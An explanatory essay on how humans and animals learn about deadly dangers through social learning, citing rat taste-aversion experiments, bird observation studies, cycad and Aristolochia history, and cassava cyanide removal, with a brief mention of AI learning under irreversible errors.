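# Learning about deadly dangers from inherited knowledge, in human societies and in AI agents

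## How anyone learns about a danger that kills the learner

People and other animals learn much of what they know by trial and error, but this works only if the learner survives the error. Someone who dies from eating a poisonous mushroom cannot learn from the mistake. Yet people in most parts of the world know which local fungi and animals to avoid, and how to turn some very poisonous roots and seeds into ordinary food.

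An *irreversible error* is a mistake after which the learner cannot return to its earlier position. Death is the extreme case, but machines can make irreversible errors too. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They point out that nearly all of the mathematical theory of learning assumes that a learner can recover from any error. Under that assumption, *exploration*, which means trying an action with an unknown result in order to learn from it, does no lasting harm. Without the assumption, a learner needs outside help, and they study learners that can ask a mentor who already acts safely.

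People have mostly relied on *social learning*, learning from what others do, say or suffer instead of from their own trials. Over generations this can produce *cumulative culture*, knowledge that many people have improved in turn until no one could have invented it alone. The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich explains the treatment of poisonous plants this way. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* summarises his account. Somebody stumbles on one step that seems to make a plant less risky, others copy it, and later somebody adds another. None of them has to know what the step does to the poison. *Causal opacity* means that a practice works although its users cannot tell why a given step matters.

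### Twenty unknown plants

Suppose a valley holds twenty unknown plants, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of being deadly. A person who sets out to try them all survives with probability 0.9^20, about 12 per cent. On average this person tastes just under nine plants. If one is fatal and nobody is watching, what the person learned from the earlier plants is also lost.

If twenty people in a band of 100 each try a different plant while the rest look on, the band should expect two deaths (20 × 0.1), after which every survivor knows which of the twenty plants are deadly. If each of the 100 explored the valley alone instead, about 88 would die. Each taster in the band still runs a 1 in 10 risk, so fewer people die only because the band shares the results. Luck makes little difference to this comparison, since the chance of losing more than five tasters is about 1 per cent.

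The answers also outlast the people who found them. If ten generations each had to test the plants this way, the expected number of deaths would be twenty, but it stays at two if the first generation tests them and the others remember the results.

The band could instead refuse everything unfamiliar. Nobody would die of poison, but the band would go without the harmless plants, on average eighteen of the twenty. In a hungry year, that could kill more people than the tasting.

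### What the sum takes for granted

The band gets its answers for two lives only if four conditions hold:

- Somebody sees the harm.
- Somebody identifies its cause.
- The group keeps the warning.
- The environment stays the same.

A simulation in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* (Lindström, Selbing and Olsson, 2016) shows why learning about a deadly danger requires a surviving witness. A hundred simulated agents repeatedly choose among ten options that pay rewards between 0 and 20. Up to seven of the options also carry a 50 per cent chance of death each time they are chosen. Some agents learn from others only by inheriting their parent's estimate of each option's value. They inherit nothing about the fatal outcomes, because an agent that meets one dies and has no further offspring. Other agents also watch one randomly chosen companion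 in each round. If the companion dies, the watcher records the outcome as −1,000, and its offspring inherit the lowered estimate. In dangerous environments where the rewards kept shifting, agents that both watched and inherited tended to take over the population.

As Lindström and colleagues acknowledge, these conditions make social learning look better than it is, because copying carries no penalty and introduces no mistakes. Observers also always know exactly which option caused a death. Real onlookers have to work out what made someone sick when that person ate several things, drank from a stream and slept on damp ground.

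Mild harm is easier to observe and to trace to its cause, because the victim survives to describe the symptoms and recall the meal, and a doubter can repeat the trial. Many plant poisons do harm only above a certain amount. *How did we learn which plants are safe to eat?* (Naiker and Johnson, 2026) illustrates this with green potatoes and rhubarb leaves. A cautious taster who takes only a nibble may therefore get a stomach ache where a plateful would cause something worse, although some plants are dangerous even in that amount.

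Biologists have met the same puzzle in coral snakes. A predator that attacks a deadly snake will often not live to learn its colours, so it is unclear how bright warning rings could protect the snake. One proposal is that predators learn from false coral snakes, which have similar rings and a milder venom, and afterwards avoid both. Another is that the aversion is inborn. Hand-reared motmots, a family of tropical birds, avoided red and yellow rings without having learned to. Natural selection can produce such an aversion because animals that lack it leave fewer descendants. When Lindström and colleagues let such inborn tendencies evolve in some of their runs, deaths fell sharply, but the agents also collected less reward because they stuck to a few options when better ones were available. An inborn aversion can keep an animal from eating a plant, but it cannot supply a method for making the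 plant edible.

An episode from James Cook's first Pacific voyage shows the same food causing both quick and slow harm. In 1770, on the east coast of Australia, the crew of the *Endeavour* found the hulls of cycad nuts around Aboriginal hearths. *Joseph Banks's Descriptions of Places* (2004), a modern transcription of the naturalist's journal, records that the men took the hulls as a sign that the nuts were food. Those who ate them soon suffered "a hearty fit of vomiting and purging" and did not try again. The ship's hogs ate the nuts eagerly and seemed well for about a week, so anyone who stopped watching on the sixth day would have thought the nuts were safe for them. Then all the hogs fell ill, and two died.

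Slower poisons can escape notice for centuries. Healers in China and Europe have used *Aristolochia* plants as medicine for about two thousand years, a history that *Synthesis and Cytotoxicity Evaluation of Denitroaristolochic Acids* (2025) traces back to a Chinese text of about 200 BC. The plants contain acids that destroy the kidneys and cause cancer. *Traditional Herbal Medicine in Mesoamerica* (2020) explains that the damage appears so long after the dose that most people have no reason to connect the two. The danger became widely recognized only after 1993, when doctors reported rapid scarring of the kidneys in women whose slimming regimen mistakenly included *Aristolochia* root. *The quest for modernisation of traditional Chinese medicine* (2013), which recounts the case, treats long use as an indication of safety but not proof. Older Chinese texts did advise caution and warn against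 taking the drugs for long, which suggests that someone had noticed a problem, but the warnings were too general to keep the plants out of use.

### Records that survivors leave

The hulls by the fires were a record left by survivors, and they correctly showed that people ate those nuts. They didn't show how people treated the nuts first, because soaking leaves no trace beside a hearth. Banks notes that the men who fell ill had been forewarned but trusted the local example anyway, and he guesses that the inhabitants had some way of destroying the poison.

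Later in the voyage, people on Princes Island, off Java, told Banks of such a method. They said they cut the nuts into thin slices, dried them in the sun, steeped them in fresh water for three months, pressed out the water and dried them again. Even then, they ate the nuts only in times of scarcity, mixed with rice.

Even complete testimony from a survivor can mislead. Suppose a plant kills half of those who eat it, and ten people in ten separate camps try it. About five survive, and all of them recommend it. In the simulation, an agent may likewise choose a dangerous option, collect the reward, survive, and pass on a favourable estimate. Correcting the error requires someone to count the deaths as well as the survivors.

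Warnings are hard to preserve, partly because a warning that works removes the evidence for it. Once nobody eats the plant raw, nobody falls ill from it, and the young have only their elders' word that it was ever dangerous. Causal opacity makes this worse, because people who don't know what a step is for can't easily defend it against someone in a hurry. Details also get lost in retelling. Banks had earlier recorded a second-hand version of the cycad treatment with 24 hours of steeping, compared with three months on Princes Island, and a reader who had only his journal could not tell whether a day was enough. Three years later, after the material had changed hands once, the corresponding passage of the published account, *Voyages in the Southern Hemisphere* (1773), left out the steeping and offered only a guess that the poison is in the juice and that the dried pulp may be wholesome.

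A warning that a group keeps perfectly can still go out of date. In a further set of runs, Lindström and colleagues let the dangerous option change, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per round. Agents that both watched others and inherited estimates clearly dominated, presumably because watching reveals the new danger and inheritance passes that knowledge on. But populations collapsed when there was more than one dangerous option at a time. Inherited warnings help when dangers change slowly enough for the parents' information to be right on average. A group that moves into a new valley faces different dangers immediately, so its inherited warnings may no longer apply.

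### When nobody is left to warn the others

All of this assumes that an error kills only one person or a few. If the band of 100 serves each new plant at a common meal, everyone tries it at the same time, so the band faces the same odds as the lone taster. It has a 12 per cent chance of surviving all twenty plants, and otherwise everyone dies.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorts risks by how many people they strike (one person, a local group or all humankind) and by whether the victims can recover. He lists poisonous foods among the hazards that people have learned to manage by trial and error. Even if a meal killed a whole band, neighbours might learn from it if they found the camp and the remains of the food. No neighbours could learn from a disaster that ended humankind or crippled it for good, so Bostrom argues that the only workable approach is to foresee such dangers and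 pay for prevention before the first instance. His earliest man-made example is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some of those involved worried might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but they had to judge the risk before the test, because if the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have been left to record the result.

### Poisonous plants that people eat

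Human groups have built up a great deal of knowledge about dangers where an error kills only a few people at a time. *A Survey of Traditional Methods Employed for the Detoxification of Plant Foods* (Johns and Kubo, 1988) draws on reports from around the world to list 216 species of plants, lichens, fungi and algae, in 137 genera and 65 families, that people eat after treating them to remove poison. Johns and Kubo counted a treatment only if it was explicitly reported to remove poison or bitterness, so the total does not include ordinary cooking. Acorns, cycads, yams, cassava and the taro family stand out. All are abundant sources of starch, which may be why people made the effort to detoxify them.

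The survey sorts the treatments into seven families, though many procedures combine several of them.

| Method | How it works | A case in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | Heat breaks some poisons down and disables poisonous proteins | Pandanus fruit, Australia |
| Leaching | The poison dissolves in water and leaves the food; warmth and changes of water speed this up | Cycad seeds, Australia |
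| Fermenting | Microbes change the chemistry of food that people bury or seal in a container | *Pangium* seeds, tropical Asia |
| Adding clay | Poison molecules stick to the large surface of the fine particles | Wild potatoes, western North America |
| Drying | Volatile poisons evaporate, usually in the sun | Hinau fruit, New Zealand |
| Grating or pounding | Broken cells let the plant's own enzymes split the poison before anyone eats it, and expose more tissue to water | Cassava, many regions |
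| Adding ash or acid | A change in acidity splits some poisons and makes others easier to dissolve | Acorns, eastern North America |

The order of steps in preparing a food can matter for reasons that a cook cannot see. Some plants contain cyanogenic glucosides, compounds that release cyanide when the tissue is broken or digested. Grating such a plant mixes the compound with an enzyme from the same tissue, which releases the cyanide into the air. Heat can destroy that enzyme, so a cook who heats the plant before grating it may leave the poison in the food, where bacterial enzymes can still release the cyanide later.

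Nobody recorded how these methods began. Johns and Kubo suggest that people could have noticed by accident that heating, leaching, fermenting and drying change the taste of food. They also report the idea that people first used certain plants to poison fish, left them lying in streams, and later found the plants fit to eat. Ash might have been introduced on the hot stones that cooks dropped into water to boil it. If people went by taste, much of the improvement could have happened without deaths, because bitterness would have warned them before they got sick. But taste is a reliable guide only where bitterness falls along with the poison.

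Processing plants for food is itself a very old practice. *The first Australian plant foods at Madjedbebe, 65,000–53,000 years ago* (2020) describes charred remains which show that the earliest known Australians ate plants that needed processing, although processing can soften food as well as remove poison.

The 216 species qualify because people treat them before eating them, but Johns and Kubo caution that researchers had seldom tested how well the treatments work. A treatment may remove enough poison to prevent sudden illness but leave a residue that does harm over months. They note that cyanide poisoning remained a problem in many parts of the world where people process cassava.

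## Taste aversion and social learning about poison in rats, birds and infants

Many animals live among poisonous plants and prey but have no recipes for removing the poison. Rats, the best-studied case, dislike bitter tastes, eat very little of a new food at first, and can connect an illness with something they tasted hours earlier. They also learn from other rats what to eat, but most experiments suggest that they do not learn what to avoid this way.

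### Bitterness and small first meals

A bitter taste can make an animal spit out a poison before the poison harms it. Case and Stevenson (2024), in *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals*, point out that even a roundworm with 302 nerve cells avoids dissolved toxins that taste bitter to humans. Rats, primates and newborn babies all gape, shake their heads and flail their forelimbs when they taste bitter quinine, and newborns have had no time to learn this from experience.

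Humans have 25 genes for bitter receptors. One of them, TAS2R16, encodes a receptor that responds to a class of plant compounds that release cyanide during digestion, including those in cassava. In a 2005 study summarised in Duke Health's *Toxins Drove Evolution of Human Taste Sense, Global Study Reveals*, Nicole Soranzo, David Goldstein and colleagues sequenced this gene in 997 people from 60 populations. One variant, K172N, arose between about 79,000 and 791,000 years ago, before early humans spread out of Africa, and quickly became common. Geneticists treat such a rapid rise as a sign of natural selection, because a variant that makes no difference to survival or reproduction usually spreads slowly, if at all. Receptors with this variant were more sensitive to five cyanide-releasing compounds, so it probably spread because people who tasted these poisons more sharply left more descendants.

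Greater sensitivity to bitterness may not have been an advantage everywhere. The less sensitive version of the receptor is still fairly common in Africa, where its distribution resembles that of genes that protect against malaria. Earlier work had linked regularly eating small amounts of cyanide-releasing food to protection from the disease, so being less sensitive to bitterness might have helped people where malaria was most common. The sensitive receptor also responds more strongly to salicin and arbutin, which have known benefits.

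Bitter food is therefore not always poisonous. Plant-eating mammals tend to tolerate bitterness better than carnivores do, presumably because they would otherwise find too little to eat. Taste can also fail to reveal danger. It is an imperfect guide to the poison left in processed cassava, and some deadly mushrooms taste pleasant.

Rats have a second defence, which works even when a poison has no warning taste. *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet* describes how they first avoid an unfamiliar food, then sample it gradually, and eat more only if no illness follows. A rat that takes only a nibble may survive a food that would kill it as a full meal, and can avoid that food afterwards. The defence fails if the poison acts so slowly that the rat eats more before it feels ill.

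This caution made rats hard to poison. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* recounts early trials in which rats rarely ate enough bait to die. Rzóska found that the survivors refused the same bait but readily ate the same poison in a different food, so they had learned to avoid the food rather than the poison.

### Taste, illness and electric shock

*Conditioned taste aversion* is the lasting avoidance of a flavour that was followed by illness, often after a single illness. The psychologist John Garcia came across it in the 1950s while studying the effects of low doses of radiation. His rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came from plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Garcia and colleagues suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When they sweetened the chamber water with saccharin, the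 rats' drinking fell sharply.

Most psychologists then assumed that the same laws of learning applied to any signal and any consequence. Garcia and Koelling (1966) tested this assumption in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. Thirsty rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Garcia and Koelling then made some of the rats ill, with X-rays or an injection of lithium, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the cues separately by measuring how much the rats drank of sweet water without the light and noise, and of plain water with them.

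| Punishment in training | Sweet water, no light or noise | Plain water, with light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Strong avoidance | Little avoidance |
| Shock to the feet | Little avoidance | Strong avoidance |

The experiment was important because each punishment affected a different cue, as the table shows. Neither a more noticeable taste nor a harsher punishment would explain this on its own. If the taste had been easier to notice than the light and noise, both sets of rats would have avoided the sweet water more. If illness had been a harsher punishment than shock, the sick rats would have avoided both kinds of water more than the shocked rats did. Garcia, McGowan and colleagues got the same pattern in 1968 with food pellets, using pellet size in place of the light and noise.

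The lack of control groups was a serious gap in the original experiment, however. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) explains critics' objection that illness might make a rat wary of tastes in general, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises in general, without the rat connecting either one with what came before it. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that this general wariness exists but soon fades. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise straight after a shock but not five minutes later. They avoided a new sweet taste 35 minutes after a lithium injection but not six hours later.

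To rule this out, Miller and Domjan gave each rat a single training trial in which licking the spout produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. Some rats then got a shock, and others were made ill with lithium. The next day each rat got the other punishment, so that only the order differed. Control rats got harmless injections of salt water. Several days later, the rats almost completely avoided the light if a shock had followed it and the saccharin if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of connecting the light with illness or the saccharin with shock.

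Gemberling and Domjan tested one-day-old rats because adults might have learned the connection between taste and illness over a lifetime of meals. Newborn rats cannot yet see or hear, so a cardboard floor replaced the light and noise. Illness made the pups avoid saccharin but not the cardboard, and shock did the reverse, so the connection needs very little experience after birth, if any.

### Illness hours after the meal

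In most experiments on learning, an animal fails to connect two events that are more than a few seconds apart. Such learning would not protect it from most poisons, which have to reach the gut or the blood before the animal feels sick. Garcia (1981), in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, recalls that animals given a sweet drink developed an aversion to it that was hardly weaker when the injection that made them ill came up to 30 minutes later. Two journals rejected the paper that reported this. The aversion had not weakened in rats that Garcia and colleagues first tested a month after the illness.

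Smith and Roll tested how long after a drink rats could be made ill and still learn to avoid it. *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday* (Spector, 2019) describes how they let rats drink saccharin for 20 minutes and exposed different groups to X-rays 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours afterwards. A day later they gave the rats a choice between saccharin and water for 48 hours. The rats avoided saccharin to some degree at every delay, although the result at 12 hours was statistically marginal. With sugar, the longest delay that produced an aversion was 6 hours. Rotation can also cause an aversion, without radiation or a drug. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay, speed, and duration of rotation*, Green and Rachlin spun rats on a turntable up to 9 hours after a drink of saccharin, and the rats avoided it afterwards.

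The longer the delay between drinking and poisoning, the weaker the aversion rats learn. *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats* (Kalat and Rozin, 1973) proposed that rats learn during the delay that the taste is safe, rather than forgetting it. Kalat and Rozin compared rats that drank a new solution half an hour before poisoning with rats that drank it twice, four hours and half an hour before. If forgetting weakened the aversion, the second drink should have refreshed the memory, and the rats that drank twice should have learned at least as strong an aversion. They learned a weaker one in all three versions of the experiment with these delays and in a fourth with shorter delays. In another experiment, a single drink three weeks before the poisoning reduced the aversion to a solution about as much as a drink the day before. Since the rats remembered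 a taste for weeks, forgetting it within hours could not be why long delays weakened the aversion.

This makes a slow poison especially dangerous, because the rat already treats the food as safe by the time the poison takes effect. The *Endeavour*'s hogs fell ill about a week after they began eating cycad nuts, far longer than any delay in these experiments.

### What the link with taste saves, and when it misfires

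The built-in link between taste and illness narrows down the possible causes. Suppose that in the six hours before it fell ill, a rat visited five places, heard ten unusual noises, met four other rats and tasted four foods, one of them new. Any of these 23 things could have preceded the illness by coincidence, and a rat that had to test them one by one would risk poisoning itself again. The link with taste leaves only the four foods, and the rat will mostly avoid the new one. Kalat and Rozin cite experiments in which rats drank a familiar and an unfamiliar solution before becoming ill. The rats formed a much stronger aversion to the unfamiliar solution, even when they had drunk the familiar one more recently.

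A distinctive taste can also help an animal learn to connect illness with a cue it would otherwise not connect with it, such as colour. Garcia describes hawks that fell ill after eating a black mouse. When the black mouse tasted like any other, the hawks later refused both black and white mice. When it also had a distinctive taste, they backed away from the next black mouse on sight but went on eating white ones.

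The same link produces mistaken aversions when something other than food causes the illness. *Classical Conditioning* retells an anecdote about the psychologist Martin Seligman, who became sick the night after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. The cause was probably flu, but even after learning this, Seligman could not stand the sauce. *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour* (Curtis, de Barra and Aunger, 2011) reports that people who feel sick from chemotherapy can develop a lasting aversion to food they ate before the treatment. Such aversions tend to persist because people who avoid the food don't find out that it was harmless.

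The kind of illness also matters. Case and Stevenson describe rats that ate a new food together with lactose, which adult rats cannot digest. The rats got cramps and bloating, and later avoided the food. Rats that ate a new food with lithium, which causes nausea, also avoided it, but they gaped at it as if it tasted bitter. The nausea had apparently made the food taste bad to them, which may be why Seligman's knowledge about the flu made no difference to him.

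Curtis and colleagues call taste aversion learning efficient but risky, because it can begin only after an illness. An animal can learn a great deal from one mild poisoning, but if its first dose is fatal, it could have benefited only from what had happened to others.

### What rats learn from each other's breath

A rat that meets another rat smells its breath and afterwards prefers whatever food it smelled there. The signal is the smell of the food combined with carbon disulfide, a compound in rats' breath. *Effect of demonstrator reliability and recency of last demonstration* (Agee and Monfils, 2018) describes the standard test. One rat, the demonstrator, eats chow flavoured with cinnamon or cocoa, for example, and then spends half an hour with a second rat, the observer. The observer then chooses between that flavour and another new one. The preference can last for months. Observers can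 acquire it even under anaesthesia or with no other rat present, if they smell the food together with carbon disulfide.

In the 1980s Bennett Galef and colleagues found that rats came to prefer, rather than avoid, a food they had smelled on the breath of a sick companion. Later studies have repeatedly found that sick companions pass on the preference as effectively as healthy ones. Yet rats can tell when a companion is sick. Noble, Todd and Tuci (2001), in *Explaining Social Learning of Food Preferences without Aversions*, point to experiments in which rats drank a liquid while sharing a cage with a poisoned rat and avoided that liquid afterwards. Rats can also smell what a sick companion has eaten, but they apparently do not combine the two pieces of information.

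Agee and Monfils tested whether rats that fell ill after eating a food they had learned about from a companion would at least stop trusting that companion. Each of 24 observers lived with two other rats. It learned about anise-flavoured chow from one and, two days later, about marjoram-flavoured chow from the other, and ate each food after learning about it. Eighteen observers received an injection of lithium, to make them ill, after one of these meals and a harmless injection after the other. The remaining six received only harmless injections. Both companions then ate other new flavours, and the observer met them together before choosing between those flavours.

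The injected rats avoided the food they had eaten before becoming ill, but they ate just as much of the next food that the same companion introduced, so they had learned about the flavour and not about the companion. Agee and Monfils also found, unexpectedly, that the observers preferred the food of whichever companion they had learned from more recently.

Another experiment tested whether illness would make rats rely less on companions in general. It didn't appear to, but each group had only three rats, so the result is weak evidence. The way the experiment used flavours also meant that Agee and Monfils could not confirm that these rats had acquired a preference from their companions. They suggest that one bad experience may not be enough to destroy the observers' trust, but that repeated illness might. In earlier work, Kuan and Colwill found that observers preferred the food of a healthy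 demonstrator to that of a sick one, but Galef and Whiskin could not reproduce the result.

Masuda and Aou (2009), in *Social Transmission of Avoidance Behavior under Situational Change in Learned and Unlearned Rats*, tested whether rats would avoid a place, not a food. Their rats did respond to a companion's suffering, which may seem to contradict Galef, and Gariépy, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *Social learning in humans and other animals*, even cite the experiment as evidence that rats pass on food avoidance. The rats could go from a lit compartment into a dark one, which rats normally prefer, but some had received a single shock in the dark one. The next day, none of the shocked rats went in within five minutes, while the others all went in within one.

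Masuda and Aou later let the shocked rats get used to the dark compartment without further shocks, until most of them entered again after about two minutes. Each rat then stayed behind a mesh while a companion went in, got a shock and came back. Rats that had been shocked before now took longer to go in, but rats that had never been shocked went in as quickly as before. The companion's shock revived fear only in rats that had already learned it, which is compatible with Galef's finding that an inexperienced rat does not learn to avoid a food from a sick companion.

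A companion could also weaken a rat's fear. When the compartment was safe, rats that remembered the shock went in sooner if they had a companion, especially one that had never been shocked. This helped them find out that the danger had gone. If the floor had still been electrified, the same influence would have led them into another shock.

### Why a sick rat's breath might still be good evidence

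Noble and colleagues suggest that rats ignore sickness in their companions because they rarely meet a poisoned rat that is still alive. They tested this in a simulation with up to 500 rats, in which a tenth of the food types were toxic and new types kept appearing. The rats inherited tendencies to try new foods, to smell the breath of nest-mates, and to check whether they were sick. Rats that ate well had more offspring, so successful tendencies spread. Noble and colleagues varied the chance that a toxic meal would kill and ran each version for 25,000 simulated days, or more than 80 generations.

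When a toxic meal killed less than about 30 per cent of the time, the simulated rats evolved to try new foods themselves and ignore each other's breath. At around 40 per cent, they evolved to rely on each other's breath and check for sickness, so they learned both preferences and aversions. Above about 55 per cent, they still relied on each other's breath but did not check for sickness, which is how real rats behave.

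Checking whether a rat is sick before copying its food choice becomes less useful as the poison gets deadlier, because fewer poisoned rats survive to be copied. Suppose 1,000 rats each eat one food chosen at random, and a tenth of the foods are toxic. About 900 rats eat something harmless, and 100 eat poison. If the poison kills 90 per cent of those who eat it, only 10 of them come home sick, so about 1 per cent of the living rats carry the smell of a toxic food. An observer that copies any living rat therefore cuts its risk of choosing a toxic food from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, and checking for sickness could remove only that last 1 per cent. If the poison kills 40 per cent, 60 sick rats come home, and checking is more useful because more than 6 per cent of the survivors carry the smell of a toxic food. Checking also used a little energy in the simulation, so it disappeared once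 there were too few sick rats to justify it.

This explanation depends on how deadly the poisons in rats' natural surroundings have been, and Noble and colleagues say data on the ecology of wild rats are limited. It is also hard to reconcile with rats' own ability to learn from illness. If nearly every poisoned rat died, natural selection would have had little opportunity to produce the aversions Garcia studied, or to favour small first meals. The model does not address this problem because it gave the simulated rats the ability to learn from illness from the start.

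Galef had also suggested that rats' individual defences work so well that they gain little by learning aversions from others. This explanation better fits the rats that survived Rzóska's bait, because they ate too little to die and learned from a single illness. Both explanations could be partly right.

### Birds that watch others reject food

Some birds do learn from others what to avoid. Noble and colleagues mention that red-winged blackbirds avoid a bad-tasting food after seeing another blackbird react to it just once, and that day-old chicks have a similar ability. However, adult hens in a study that Gariépy and colleagues review learned from others what to eat but not what to avoid.

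Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues (2021), in *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure on novel prey signals*, tested whether birds do this outside the laboratory. They studied 191 electronically tagged wild birds (79 blue tits and 112 great tits) in a Cambridgeshire wood. Three feeding stations offered palatable almond flakes in one colour and unpalatable flakes in another, and sensors recorded which feeder each bird visited. They repeated the experiment with three pairs of colours, and each time the share of visits to the unpalatable almonds fell below 10 per cent within eight days.

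The birds could have learned this by tasting, so Hämäläinen and colleagues had to estimate how much each bird had seen. They first recorded which birds tended to feed together when all the almonds were plain. For each bird *i* they then calculated the expected number of times it had watched another bird visit the unpalatable feeder:

*O*ᵢ = Σⱼ *N*ⱼ × *a*ᵢⱼ

Here *N*ⱼ is the number of visits that bird *j* had made to the unpalatable almonds so far, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the association between birds *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. A companion with an association of 0.2 that had made ten such visits would add two expected observations.

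The more such observations a bird was likely to have made, the less likely it was to choose the unpalatable colour, even after Hämäläinen and colleagues accounted for its own visits. This held for all three pairs of colours. The pattern also fitted the actual network of companions better than a simulated one in which every bird was equally likely to see every other. Whether the companion belonged to the same species made no difference. Adults had more influence than young birds, most clearly in the experiment with yellow and orange almonds. Seeing others eat the palatable almonds had a weaker and less consistent effect.

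Nobody directly observed the birds watching one another, so the result depends on the assumption that birds that usually feed together see each other's meals. The almonds were also only unpleasant, not deadly, so the experiment shows that avoidance can spread from survivors but doesn't show what birds would learn from a companion that died.

A tit that bites into something unpleasant immediately wipes its beak and shakes its head, so an onlooker can see both the food and the reaction. A poisoned rat may fall ill hours later, back in the nest and after several different meals. Its companion would have to work out which smell on its breath came from the poison. This difference in timing might explain part of the contrast between the species, although the experiments above did not test it.

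### Disgusted faces and infants' caution with plants

A gape helps an animal get rid of what is in its mouth, and others can learn from seeing it. Curtis and colleagues report that a disgusted face is recognizable across human cultures. Someone who sees a person grimace and spit out a berry can learn to avoid that kind of berry without tasting it, and the person who tasted it usually survives. Infant macaques also eat less of a food their mothers have developed an aversion to, according to Gariépy and colleagues.

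Researchers disagree about whether the grimace at a bitter taste is disgust. Curtis and colleagues regard disgust as a system for avoiding infection, which humans share with many animals. The psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues argue that a newborn's grimace shows only distaste, and that disgust itself develops later, with the help of culture. Case and Stevenson report Rozin's observation that infants do not reject faeces and that disgust appears at about age four or five. On either view, babies put many things into their mouths that older children would refuse.

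Babies usually explore things with their hands and then their mouths, which makes plants a particular danger, since even a taste of some can do harm. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologists Annie Wertz and Karen Wynn found that infants between 8 and 18 months old took longer to touch plants than other kinds of objects. Even a short hesitation gives an adult more time to step in.

Infants also need to find out which plants are food. In another set of experiments, Wertz and Wynn let 18-month-olds watch an adult take fruit from a plant and from a man-made object and put both in the mouth. The infants then mostly chose the fruit from the plant as the thing to eat. They showed no such preference if the adult had put the fruit behind an ear. Six-month-olds gave similar results in a version that measured where they looked. After watching an adult eat, the infants therefore seemed to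 learn more readily that a plant is edible than that another object is. But watching an adult eat a treated root gives an infant no hint that the raw root is poisonous, because the infant sees only the last step.

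## Bitter cassava in Amazonia and the dispute over why people follow the full preparation

Cassava, also called manioc or yuca, is one such root. People domesticated it in Amazonia, probably more than 8,000 years ago, and over 750 million people now eat it as a staple. McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues (2010) point out in *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* that it is the only staple crop that can kill people who prepare it wrongly.

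All cassava contains compounds that release cyanide, but some varieties contain far more than others. The roots of "sweet" varieties are safe to eat after boiling or roasting. "Bitter" varieties, which can release more than 100 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of fresh root and sometimes over 500, need much more processing. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon live mainly on bitter cassava, take several days to prepare it, and show no sign of long-term cyanide poisoning. Joseph Henrich argues that they cannot see what the last steps protect them from, and follow the full method because they trust tradition. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin suggest a simpler explanation, that people follow the last steps because they make better bread.

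### From linamarin to cyanide

An intact root contains hardly any free cyanide. It contains linamarin, a cyanogenic glucoside, which the plant keeps apart from linamarase, the enzyme that breaks it down. The linamarin is inside the cells and the enzyme is in the cell walls. When someone grates the root, the cells burst and the two mix. The cyanide then comes free in two reactions:

1. Linamarase splits linamarin into glucose and an unstable compound called acetone cyanohydrin.
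2. Acetone cyanohydrin breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide.

The second reaction happens on its own if the pulp is warm enough and not too acidic. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* (2026) gives the thresholds as 35 °C and pH 5. Another enzyme in the root can also cause it. Hydrogen cyanide dissolves in water and evaporates easily, so a cook can press it out with the juice or drive it off with heat.

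Cooks must grate the root before they heat it, because heat destroys the linamarase. Boiling, steaming, baking or frying whole roots or chips usually leaves at least half the cyanide in the food, according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* (2019), a European review.

Removing the cyanide takes several steps. In one set of measurements on dry cassava flour in Brazil, the roots contained 160 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, which fell to 149 after grinding, 68 after pressing and 5 after roasting. Grinding starts the reactions that turn the poison into forms that pressing and roasting can remove. It hardly changes the total because the total includes cyanide still bound in linamarin and acetone cyanohydrin.

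Soaking time also matters for another kind of Brazilian flour, which people make by soaking the roots before grinding them. Cyanide in these roots fell only from 321 to 297 milligrams per kilogram in the first day of soaking, but was down to 64 after four days. Someone who learned to soak the roots but not for how long could easily stop after a day, with nearly all the poison still there.

### What Tukanoan women do, and what it removes

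Henrich describes the Tukanoan method in a chapter of *The Secret of Our Success*, excerpted at length in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* A woman scrapes the roots, grates them, and washes the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fibre. She boils the liquid to make a drink. The starch and fibre sit for two more days before she bakes them into bread. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

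The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured cyanide at successive stages of the Indigenous methods she studied in northwest Amazonia and found that it fell at each one. The full process typically removed 97 to 99 per cent. In a kilogram of roots that can release 400 milligrams of cyanide, the full process would leave 4 to 12 milligrams, while boiling alone would usually leave 200 or more. The lethal dose is between 0.5 and 3.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 30 to 210 milligrams for a person who weighs 60 kilograms. The boiled roots could therefore contain a fatal amount, if bacteria in the gut released all of it at once.

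A large dose of cyanide stops cells from using oxygen. *Edible Tubers as a Source of Bioactive Compounds in Baked Goods* lists nausea, dizziness, headache and laboured breathing among the symptoms, which can begin within minutes and end in convulsions and death. With cassava, the symptoms often take a few hours to appear, presumably because gut bacteria need time to break down the linamarin. Either way, the victim has a good chance of suspecting the meal.

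The body can turn small doses of cyanide into thiocyanate, which is less toxic and easier to excrete, but this requires sulphur from protein, and thiocyanate can itself harm the thyroid. People who keep eating small amounts of cyanide for months or years, in food that may taste perfectly good, can develop goitre, nerve damage or konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs that mainly affects people whose diet is also poor in protein.

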